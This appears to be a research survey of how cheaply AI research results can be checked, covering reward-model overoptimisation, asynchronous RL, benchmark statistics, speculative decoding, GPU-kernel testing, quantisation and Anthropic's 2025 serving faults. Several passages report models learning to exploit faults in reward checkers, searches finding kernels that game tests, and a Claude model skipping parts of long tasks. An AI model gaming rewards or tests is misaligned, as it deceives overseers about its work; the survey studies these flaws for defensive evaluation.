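M is the amount of preference data and K measures the optimisation effort. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation doesn't help without more data, and the returns from adding data shrink quickly. The largest possible gain grows with the square root of log M, so doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this rule fitted the results better than three alternatives. The researchers haven't yet tested it on human preferences or on reinforcement learning itself.

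Programs that check answers can also have exploitable faults, and small models are poor at revealing them. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit a fault if it is too weak to produce an answer that triggers it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning such exploits even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A reward can therefore pass a test on a small model, or on one from another family, and fail on the model it was made for. Short runs can also miss faults, since some exploits appear only after long training.

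Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement-learning environments, which combine a set of tasks with a way to score them. It isn't easy to verify that an environment is sound, and it is unclear how much harm many flawed ones would do.

### The same reward with fewer GPU-hours

Some post-training research aims only to reach the same result with less compute. Solving Khatri's formula for C gives the GPU-hours needed to reach a pass rate R:

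C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

Asynchronous training is the main example. One group of chips generates answers while another uses them to update the model. In Khatri's setup, 64 chips generated answers and 16 trained the model. Both groups work continuously, because waiting for each other would leave many chips idle. As a result, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated. If that version is too old, the model learns from mistakes it no longer makes.

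Measuring speed alone would miss this. Suppose asynchronous training gets through 50 percent more steps per hour but needs 20 percent more steps to reach the same pass rate. It then saves 1 − 1.2/1.5, or 20 percent, of the training time. If it also lowers the ceiling, the saving depends on how far the developer plans to train. The table uses invented values. Both methods have a starting pass rate of 0.35 and a B of 1.9. The synchronous method has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 4,000, and the asynchronous method has a ceiling of 0.59 and a C_mid of 2,500.

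| Target pass rate | Synchronous, GPU-hours | Asynchronous, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4,700 | 3,300 |
| 0.58 | 11,700 | 13,000 |
| 0.60 | 21,800 | Never |

A short test would show a saving of about 30 percent, even though the method is worse for anyone who needs a pass rate of 0.58 or higher.

A well-designed asynchronous method can avoid this loss. Khatri and colleagues compared two designs. In one, the chips write a large batch of answers and then use it for several updates, so the later updates rely on old answers. In the other, called PipelineRL, the training chips send each update immediately to the chips writing answers, even if those are halfway through one. PipelineRL was much more efficient, and its ceiling was slightly higher. Letting the training chips get up to eight steps ahead worked as well as a limit of four.

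Even the software used to write the answers can affect learning. It usually computes probabilities slightly differently from the training software, because its developers have optimised it for speed. Using more precise arithmetic for the model's last layer in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in Khatri's early experiments. With the final recipe, the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger Scout model. A developer who tested only the smaller model might have removed the extra precision to save compute.

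Redwood Research uses asynchrony to illustrate why optimising a full-scale training run is hard to automate. An AI system can measure training steps per hour within minutes, but measuring how much asynchrony affects the model's performance takes an expensive experiment.

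## How cheaply can better prompting and scaffolding be tested?

A new prompt or scaffold usually costs little to test, because the developer only has to run an existing model. Redwood Research lists some prompting and scaffolding experiments as AI research whose results are cheap to verify, if a good, cheap benchmark exists. The main difficulty is noise, since a benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't reliably detect a gain of a few points.

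Developers can reduce the cost further by using fewer test items, fewer attempts at each item, shorter tasks or a cheaper model. Cutting items or attempts mostly makes the result noisier, while shorter tasks and cheaper models can also change which prompt or scaffold performs best.

### How many items a small gain needs

A benchmark's items are a sample of all the similar tasks its designers could have chosen. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error of its score is

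√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a prompt succeeds on 60 percent of 200 test items, the standard error of its success rate is about 3.5 percentage points. If the developer tests the old and new prompts on 200 different items each, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points. For a 3-point gain to equal two standard errors, each prompt needs about 2,100 items.

Even then, a real 3-point gain would fall short of the threshold about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to be below 3 points as above. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for choosing the number of items in advance. By that formula, each version needs about 4,200 items for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

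These figures assume independent items. MGSM, a maths benchmark, asks the same 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails a question in French will often fail it in German too. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points for an Anthropic model when he allowed for this, compared with 0.86 when he treated all 2,500 items as independent, so the benchmark was about as informative as 700 independent items. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

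### Testing both versions on the same items

A developer can get more from the same number of items by running both prompts on all of them. Suppose the results on 200 items are as follows:

| | New prompt succeeds | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt succeeds | 108 | 12 |
| Old prompt fails | 18 | 62 |

The old prompt scores 60 percent and the new one 63. Only the 30 items on which the prompts disagree affect the difference, and its standard error is

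√((30/200 − 0.03²)/200) ≈ 2.7 points

The gain still can't be distinguished from noise, but with pairing, about 660 items would bring it to two standard errors, instead of 2,100 for each version. Pairing helps because both prompts are tested on the same items, so neither gets an easier set by chance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. Two prompts for the same model probably agree more often than two different models do, so pairing should reduce the variance even more when comparing prompts.

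Some noise remains because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per item reduces it. Wang's table for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows the smallest difference between two typical models that would be statistically significant:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate comparison, one answer per item | 11 points |
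| Separate comparison, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one answer per item | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

If an answer costs the same on any item, a developer should run unused items before repeating old ones. New items reduce the noise from both the model's answers and the choice of items, while repeats reduce only the noise from the answers. Repeats are most useful when the benchmark has no more items.

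Miller advises against turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a cheaper way to remove noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 100 percent, so its average score is 67 percent. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, which raises the score to 75 percent, so the developer is now measuring a different system.

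### Predicting the full score from a subset

Running a full benchmark can take a lot of compute. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, cite a model with 176 billion parameters that needed 4,200 GPU-hours for one suite of tests. Researchers have therefore developed ways to predict the full score from a few items:

1. Collect the item-by-item results of many earlier models on the full benchmark.
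2. Choose a small subset, either at random or with the help of those results. A method called Anchor Points groups items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, then picks the central item of each group.
3. Run the new model on the subset and either average its results or convert them to a full score with a formula fitted to the earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, usually with 50 items per new model. In one test, they drew the earlier and new models at random from the same collection. In the other, the earlier models were the worst-performing half and the new ones the top 30 percent, which is closer to a frontier developer's situation. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

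| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models better than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Fitted formula, 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT, 50 chosen items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, 50 random items | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |

GP-IRT estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each model. Like most of the methods, it beat a random sample when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but not when the new models were stronger. The formula was fitted to the relationship between weaker models' results on the 50 items and their full scores, and that relationship didn't hold for stronger models.

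AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the exception. It uses the earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every item, but uses these predictions only to correct for a subset that is unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on 50 items out of 1,000, and the predictions average 55 percent on those items and 50 percent on the other 950. The subset seems to be 5 points easier than the rest, so AIPW lowers the estimate to 60 − 0.95 × 5, or about 55 percent. If the predictions are uninformative, the correction tends towards zero, leaving the random sample's score.

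AIPW's advantage for the best models was small, and a random sample of 100 items did better than AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the random sample beats every method even when the models are similar, but their averages don't quite support this. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items.

Later work has confirmed the main result. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also found that a random sample beat every method except AIPW when the new models were outside the range of the earlier ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that methods fitted to older models did worse than random sampling on newer ones.

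Their own method, BestRand, changes random sampling only slightly. It draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which five existing models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool of items. With a fifth of the items, its error on newer models was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for random sampling. Benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, were harder to shrink. With a tenth of the items, random sampling had an error of 5.5 points on agent benchmarks and 3.2 on text benchmarks.

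A developer comparing two prompts usually doesn't need their scores on the full benchmark. Ling and colleagues show that much of the error from testing on a subset is a shift shared by all models, because the subset is easier or harder than the whole benchmark. Running both prompts on the same random subset cancels most of that shift.

The subset still has to be large enough to separate the two versions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that with 10 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method correctly ranked two models that were 2 points apart more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 items, even random sampling was right more than 90 percent of the time. Very small subsets are fine for rough sorting. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) separated strong models from weak ones with a hundredth of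 the usual computation or less.

### How large the gains have been

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which expresses a benefit as a multiple of training compute. They looked for published cases in which a model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20-fold.

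The table shows some of their estimates for prompting, scaffolding and choosing between answers.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times higher |
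| Choosing from 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times higher |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe models from 2023 or earlier, and current reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual estimates, many of which came from the papers that introduced the techniques. Even if a technique improves one benchmark as much as a large amount of extra training would, it may be less useful overall, because training tends to improve many abilities at once.

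A developer testing a scaffold should give it the same computing budget as the plain prompt. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a set of programming tasks with a plain prompt, and a scaffold that uses three times as much computation raises this to 60 percent. If a program can check the answers and the attempts are independent, three attempts with the plain prompt would solve 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, so the scaffold would be worse than simply trying again.

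Safety evaluators measure these gains for a different reason. They need to know the most a model could do with good prompts and tools, and a weak setup may hide a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. For these evaluators, missing a real gain may be worse than reporting a false one, so they have reason to use more items than a product developer would.

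### Whether a scaffold still helps the next model

A scaffold that helps one model may do little for its successor. The public evidence from 2026 consists mostly of impressions. Redwood Research, drawing on one researcher's work with Anthropic's Claude models, described scaffolds that partly made up for particular weaknesses. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of long assignments, and better prompts and scaffolding reduced the problem. A model that already finishes its assignments would gain less from the same prompts and scaffolding.

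A prompt can even become harmful when the model changes. The same researcher found Opus 4.5 a little too reluctant to use computing resources and Opus 4.6 a little too willing. An instruction to run more experiments might have helped the older model but made the newer one waste computing resources.

He still expects scaffolding in general to matter more for the next generation of models, because those models can take on larger tasks. In his experience, scaffolds are most useful when a task would fill at least a third of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Yet when he varied the prompts and the scaffold's settings on very large tasks, the results changed surprisingly little. These observations are compatible if having a reasonable scaffold matters a lot and its details matter less, but he didn't run a controlled comparison.

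Such a comparison needs four sets of results, from the old and new models with and without the scaffold. Suppose the scaffold adds 6 points to the old model and 2 to the new one, and each gain has a standard error of 2.7 points, as in the example with 200 items. If the errors are independent, the 4-point drop has a standard error of 3.9, so it could easily be chance. The test would need about 750 items for the drop to equal two standard errors. That is roughly twice as many as a 4-point gain on a single model would need, because the drop combines the errors of both gains.

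A cheaper model from the same period is also an uncertain proxy. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and that many techniques worked only in large enough models. A developer who tested such a technique on a small model might wrongly discard it.

### Tuning to the test set

Because each test is cheap, developers can try many prompts on the same items and keep the one that scores highest. Its score will tend to overstate how good it is, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and any two of them disagree on 30 of the 200 items, as in the paired example. The top scorer will beat the average by about 3.6 points through luck alone. With 100 prompts, this false gain rises to almost 5 points.

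Repeated runs don't fully solve this problem. A prompt may consistently do well on these 200 items because it contains advice that happens to suit them, and averaging 36 answers per item would only measure that advantage more precisely.

The standard protection is a held-out set, which the developer doesn't use until the prompt is final. In their study of benchmark subsets, Yauney and colleagues similarly choose items from one half of a benchmark and use the other half to check whether the results generalise. Related items, such as translations of one question, should stay in the same half. The held-out set also has to be large enough to detect the gain, which takes about 660 items in the 3-point example. If the developer looks at the result, changes the prompt and tests again, the held-out set gradually becomes another tuning set.

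Held-out items from the same benchmark may share its quirks. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to raise its score, which may not be the ability it is named for. Suppose every task in a programming benchmark involves a bug in a single file. A scaffold that always edits one file would do well on the held-out tasks but fail on bugs that span several files. Catching this requires a second benchmark or a sample of real work.

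### Longer tasks cost more to test

The cost of a comparison is the product of the number of items, the number of attempts per item, the number of versions and the cost of one attempt. Each attempt costs more on longer tasks, and the cost can grow faster than the task's length. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at every step and rereads the whole record, it reads 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 10 million over 100. Software can avoid much of the repeated computation by storing earlier calculations, but the cost still rises.

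The table uses invented prices to show what a paired test would cost if two versions each attempted the same 660 items once.

| Type of task | Cost of one attempt | Cost of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | $0.01 | $13 |
| Small programming task | $1 | $1,320 |
| Long software project | $100 | $132,000 |

At $100 per attempt, testing a prompt would cost more than 100 times as much as training a billion-parameter model, even by the highest earlier estimate. The developer might instead use 20 tasks, which would cost $4,000. If the two versions still disagreed on 15 percent of tasks, the standard error would be almost 9 percentage points, so only gains of about 17 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

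Short tasks are an unreliable test of a scaffold meant to help a model keep track of a long project. If Redwood's researcher is right about the context window, such a scaffold could make no difference on tasks that fill a tenth of the window but help a lot on tasks that fill half of it.

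## How cheaply can a speed gain in training or inference be checked?

A behaviour-preserving change makes a system faster or cheaper without changing its outputs. It is cheap to check because the developer only has to measure time and cost. Many speed gains alter the outputs a little, though, so the developer also has to measure quality.

Running time is much less noisy than a benchmark score. Suppose a change makes each training step 1 percent faster, and the time per step varies randomly by 2 percent. After 200 steps with each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is five standard errors. Measuring a 1-point benchmark gain at even two standard errors would take about 6,000 items, if the two versions' results differed on 15 percent of them.

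How much checking a change needs depends on how closely the new outputs match the old ones.

| Class of change | Example | What to check besides speed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Speculative decoding | That the code follows a procedure with a proof |
| Equal up to rounding | Rewritten GPU code | That the outputs stay very close to those of trusted code |
| Approximate | Storing parameters with 4 bits instead of 16 | Quality on the tasks the model will do |

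### Speculative decoding

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. It often spends much of that time waiting for data, with arithmetic capacity to spare. Speculative decoding uses the spare capacity to check several tokens at once. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe the procedure:

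1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right. It compares the large model's probability for each token, *p*, with the draft model's, *q*. If *q* is no larger than *p*, it keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*.
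4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*).
5. If it keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

In one example, a 97-million-parameter model generated 38 tokens in only nine runs, with the help of a 6-million-parameter draft model.

Any given final text is exactly as likely as it would be if the large model had written it alone. A made-up example with three possible tokens shows why.

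| Token | Large model | Draft model | Drafted and kept | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The draft model proposes B too often, so the software rejects two in five of those proposals. All the replacements are A, the only token that the draft model proposes too rarely. In general, the software outputs a token as an accepted proposal with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability *p* − min(*p*, *q*). These add up to *p* for any draft model, so a bad one makes the system slower but doesn't make its answers worse.

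The developer still has to measure the speed. Suppose the draft has γ tokens, the large model accepts each with probability α, and one run of the draft model takes a fraction *c* of the time of one run of the large model. The expected speed-up is then

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(γc + 1))

Leviathan and colleagues compared this formula with real timings on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. The table shows results for English-to-German translation, with seven-token drafts and the most likely token chosen every time.

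| Draft model | Tokens accepted | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million parameters | 75% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 250 million parameters | 80% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 800 million parameters | 82% | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would choose the largest draft model, which gave the smallest speed-up. The formula does better but still puts the two smaller models in the wrong order. Timing the real system takes little compute here, so developers have little reason to rely on either proxy.

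The timings came from a single chip handling one request at a time. By the researchers' formula, the fastest setup did about 2.2 times as many calculations as ordinary decoding, because it threw away the work on rejected tokens. On a server already using all its arithmetic capacity, the same method could save no time. So although the proof covers the quality of the answers, speed still has to be tested on a workload like the real one.

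*DiFR* (2025) reports that speed-ups of two to three times are still common. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no method of the same kind can reject fewer tokens without changing the output probabilities. A developer who wants fewer rejections has to use a better draft model, use several drafts at once, or accept changed output probabilities.

### Rewritten GPU code

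Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or similar chip, and programmers often speed it up by rearranging its calculations. A correct new version can therefore give slightly different numbers from the old one.

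A developer can allow for this with a tolerance test, which runs both versions on the same random inputs and requires every output to satisfy

|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|

Here *a* is the largest error allowed when the old output is zero, and *r* allows larger errors in larger outputs. The test rejects good code if the tolerance is too tight and misses real mistakes if it is too loose.

Comparing the two versions' finished answers would be too strict. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) reports that the models' 16-bit scores were so coarse that the two leading tokens tied exactly at about 1.2 percent of steps for the typical combination of model and text, or roughly six times in a 500-token answer. The smallest rounding difference can decide a tie, and every later token depends on the result. A fairer test gives both versions the same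 preceding text at each step and compares their probabilities for the next token.

Redwood Research considers writing optimised code for a precise specification an AI research task that is cheap to verify, because a developer can compare the new code with slow but correct code at small scale. It doesn't consider many optimisations of full-scale training runs cheap to verify in this way.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. The paper *AlphaEvolve* describes an experiment in which the system edited low-level GPU code for attention and made it 32 percent faster. The researchers compared every proposed edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The random tests used little enough compute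 to run on every edit, but the team evidently didn't consider them sufficient for code that would handle real requests.

*K-Search* (2026) cites KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test whether language models can write efficient GPU kernels. Such a benchmark has to measure both correctness and speed automatically, and a search through thousands of programs may find one that exploits a flaw in the test.

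If each correct output is the average of 10,000 random numbers between −1 and 1, almost all the outputs will be within 0.02 of zero. An extremely fast kernel that ignores its input and always returns zero will then pass a test that allows an error of 0.05.

Timing errors can also make code look faster than it is. GPUs work in the background, so a timer that stops when the program has handed over the work, rather than when the GPU has finished it, will show a huge false gain. If the test repeats the same input, code can store its first answer and return it without redoing the computation. A slow baseline also exaggerates the gain, even when the code does all the work and is timed correctly.

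Developers can prevent much of this by using fresh inputs of realistic sizes, waiting for the chip to finish and comparing the new code with the best existing version. In another AlphaEvolve experiment, the researchers collected the input sizes that Google's engineers used, optimised the code on half of them and tested it on the other half.

### Compressed models

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and lets the chip read them faster. The attention cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Developers can quantise this cache too, or drop some of its entries. Quantisation and dropping entries both change the outputs by more than ordinary rounding does. Asynchronous reinforcement learning is approximate as well, since the model learns from slightly outdated answers.

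Researchers have usually checked a compressed model by comparing its benchmark accuracy with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that this comparison misses many changes in individual answers. They tested six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stored the parameters with 8 bits, caused almost no flips.

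The gains and losses nearly cancel even though there are more ways to get a question wrong than right. This is because models tend to assign lower probability to their wrong answers than to their right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong ones more often. On MMLU, one 4-bit scheme changed 5 percent of Llama2-70b's right answers and 13 percent of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model with those rates originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right. It would change 30 of its right answers and 52 of its wrong ones. If half of the 52 changed to the right option, accuracy would fall from 60.0 to 59.6 percent, although 56 answers had switched between right and wrong. The standard error of that difference is about 0.75 points, so the benchmark couldn't detect the loss. Half is more than the one in three expected by chance on a four-option question, but Dutta and colleagues found that changed answers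 do land on the right option more often than chance.

Perplexity has the same weakness because it is also an average. Suppose the original model gives two correct tokens a probability of 40 percent each, and the compressed model gives them 20 and 80 percent. The perplexity is 2.5 in both cases, but the compressed model is now likely to get the first token wrong.

A compressed model could in principle flip many answers and still be as good as the original. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter anyway because developers want the compressed model to behave like the original. They also found that models with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4 and by the researchers' own reading.

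Counting flips requires running both models on the same text. Published reports more often give the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Almeida Felicio compared KL divergence with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. In that study, a flip meant a change in the most likely next token.

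The share of tokens that flipped was close to the total variation, with a typical ratio of 1.05, while the relationship between flips and KL divergence varied up to fourfold between models and texts. Among pairs of compression results from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent, the result with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11 percent of cases and the lower total variation in 1 percent. Total variation is therefore the better proxy for changed tokens, though neither measure shows whether the changes make the answers worse.

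Some flips would have happened without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by switching serving software, restarting it or grouping requests differently. Without such a baseline, a developer might blame quantisation for flips caused by ordinary rounding.

### Long texts and long reasoning

Benchmarks with short inputs can also miss the tasks that quantisation damages most, as they missed the weakness of MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with five quantisation methods, mostly on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Scores fell by less than 1 percentage point on average with the 8-bit methods, and by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points with the three 4-bit methods. The 4-bit losses grew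 as the inputs got longer.

These averages hide large differences between models. With a 4-bit method called BNB-nf4, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual test of finding facts in long texts, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. A smaller model from the same family was also a poor guide. In another comparison using BNB-nf4, Llama-3.1 8B gained 0.6 points and the 70B version lost 32, so a developer who tested only the small model would have thought the method safe.

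*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models. It recommends some settings as lossless, including one with 4-bit parameters, but also finds larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained with reinforcement learning. Both sets of results can be right, because a setting that is harmless on one kind of task may be very harmful on another.

More aggressive quantisation can also make a reasoning model write more, which cancels part of the speed gain. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) measured this on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPTQ and AWQ quantise only the parameters, while FlatQuant also quantises the attention cache and the values passed between layers.

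| Version | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| FlatQuant, 4 bits throughout | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

If quantisation doubled the number of tokens per second, the 3-bit AWQ model would still take more than twice as long per answer as the original, because its answers are 4.5 times as long. The 3-bit GPTQ model would be about 1.5 times as fast per answer instead of twice as fast. Developers who measure only tokens per second would miss the effect of longer answers.

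In 52 percent of its failures, the AWQ model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The researchers found that quantisation changed the probabilities most where the original model was already uncertain, which made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more likely. Lowering the probability of such words shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average and mostly kept or improved accuracy.

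This was the smallest of the five models tested. With the same 3-bit method, a model with 14 billion parameters lost only 4 percent of accuracy on average, and its reasoning became only modestly longer. Testing only the smallest model would have made the method look worse than it was for the larger one, the opposite of what happened with Llama.

### From a faster kernel to a faster system

A faster component speeds up the whole system only in proportion to the time it used to take. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the new total time as a share of the old:

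new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/s

Here *f* is the share of the old time that the component took, and *s* is how many times faster it has become.

Besides the attention code, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel for matrix multiplication, an operation that makes up much of the work in training Gemini, Google's main family of models. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles and multiplies them piece by piece. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size, which left the mathematical operation unchanged. The kernel became 23 percent faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent.

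We can estimate the kernel's share of training time from these two figures. If "23 percent faster" means that *s* is 1.23, the kernel's time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 percent. Dividing the 1 percent saving by 19 percent gives an *f* of about 5 percent. The 1 percent is rounded, so the true share could be from about 3 to 8 percent.

The table shows how much total time a faster component saves.

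| Component's share of the time | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 11% | 30% | 60% |

If the kernel took 5 percent of Gemini's training time, no improvement to it could have saved more than that. A 1 percent saving is still valuable for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. But a developer choosing which of two kernels to optimise would need to know each kernel's share of the total time as well as its possible speed-up.

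Amdahl's law also assumes that the components run one after another. If a chip calculates while it waits for data from other chips, and the data takes longer, speeding up the calculations saves no time. A later stage can also make an improvement redundant. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit design for one of Google's chips, but other design software would have removed them later.

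Simulating the whole system can give a better estimate. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The researchers tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that they had kept out of the search. When Google introduced it across its data centres, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. It was safe to try because it only ranked machines that the existing software had already judged suitable for a job.

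### The faults in Claude in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how they happened and why the company's tests missed them.

One fault was a routing error that sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how the company spread requests between servers raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. The other two faults involved optimisations meant to save time. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English saw Thai characters in the answer.

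The remaining fault involved both rounding and an approximation. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most likely candidates. Anthropic used an approximate search for this because it was much faster than an exact one, and any errors were supposed to affect only the least likely candidates. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the search return completely wrong results, so the most likely token could be missing from the candidates.

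An earlier workaround had hidden the bug in the approximate search. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they added the workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. It could also depend on which operations ran before or after the search, or whether debugging tools were on, so the search could easily have passed a tolerance test when run on its own.

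Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests is hard to find with a benchmark because it can lower the score by at most 0.8 points. If two runs of a system without the fault disagree on 15 percent of items by chance, the benchmark needs about 9,400 items for that drop to equal two standard errors. Comparing the chosen tokens with those from a trusted version would be far more sensitive, but only if the test reproduced the conditions in which the fault appeared.

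Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one. Its engineers had found during their investigation that the exact search was no longer much slower. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users.

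## Which research areas lack a good cheap proxy?

Good cheap proxies are hardest to find for abilities that appear only in long tasks, for the engineering of a full-scale training run, and for behaviour that people have to judge. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, also lacks a safe way to run the test that would show whether a very powerful system is aligned.

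### Which tasks are cheap to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted AI research tasks by how much judgement and computation it takes to tell good work from bad.

| Task | Verification | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing optimised code to a precise specification | Cheap | Slower code that is known to work gives the right answer at small scale |
| Building internal tools | Cheap | If the tool is simple and well specified |
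| Some prompting and scaffolding experiments | Cheap | If a good, cheap benchmark exists |
| Very small training experiments | Cheap | Their value may depend on having good ideas |
| Building reinforcement-learning environments | Doubtful | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, or how much harm flawed ones do |
| Collecting and processing data | Doubtful | None given |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | Costly | Checking speed and correctness takes expensive experiments, and some changes, such as asynchronous training, affect the model |

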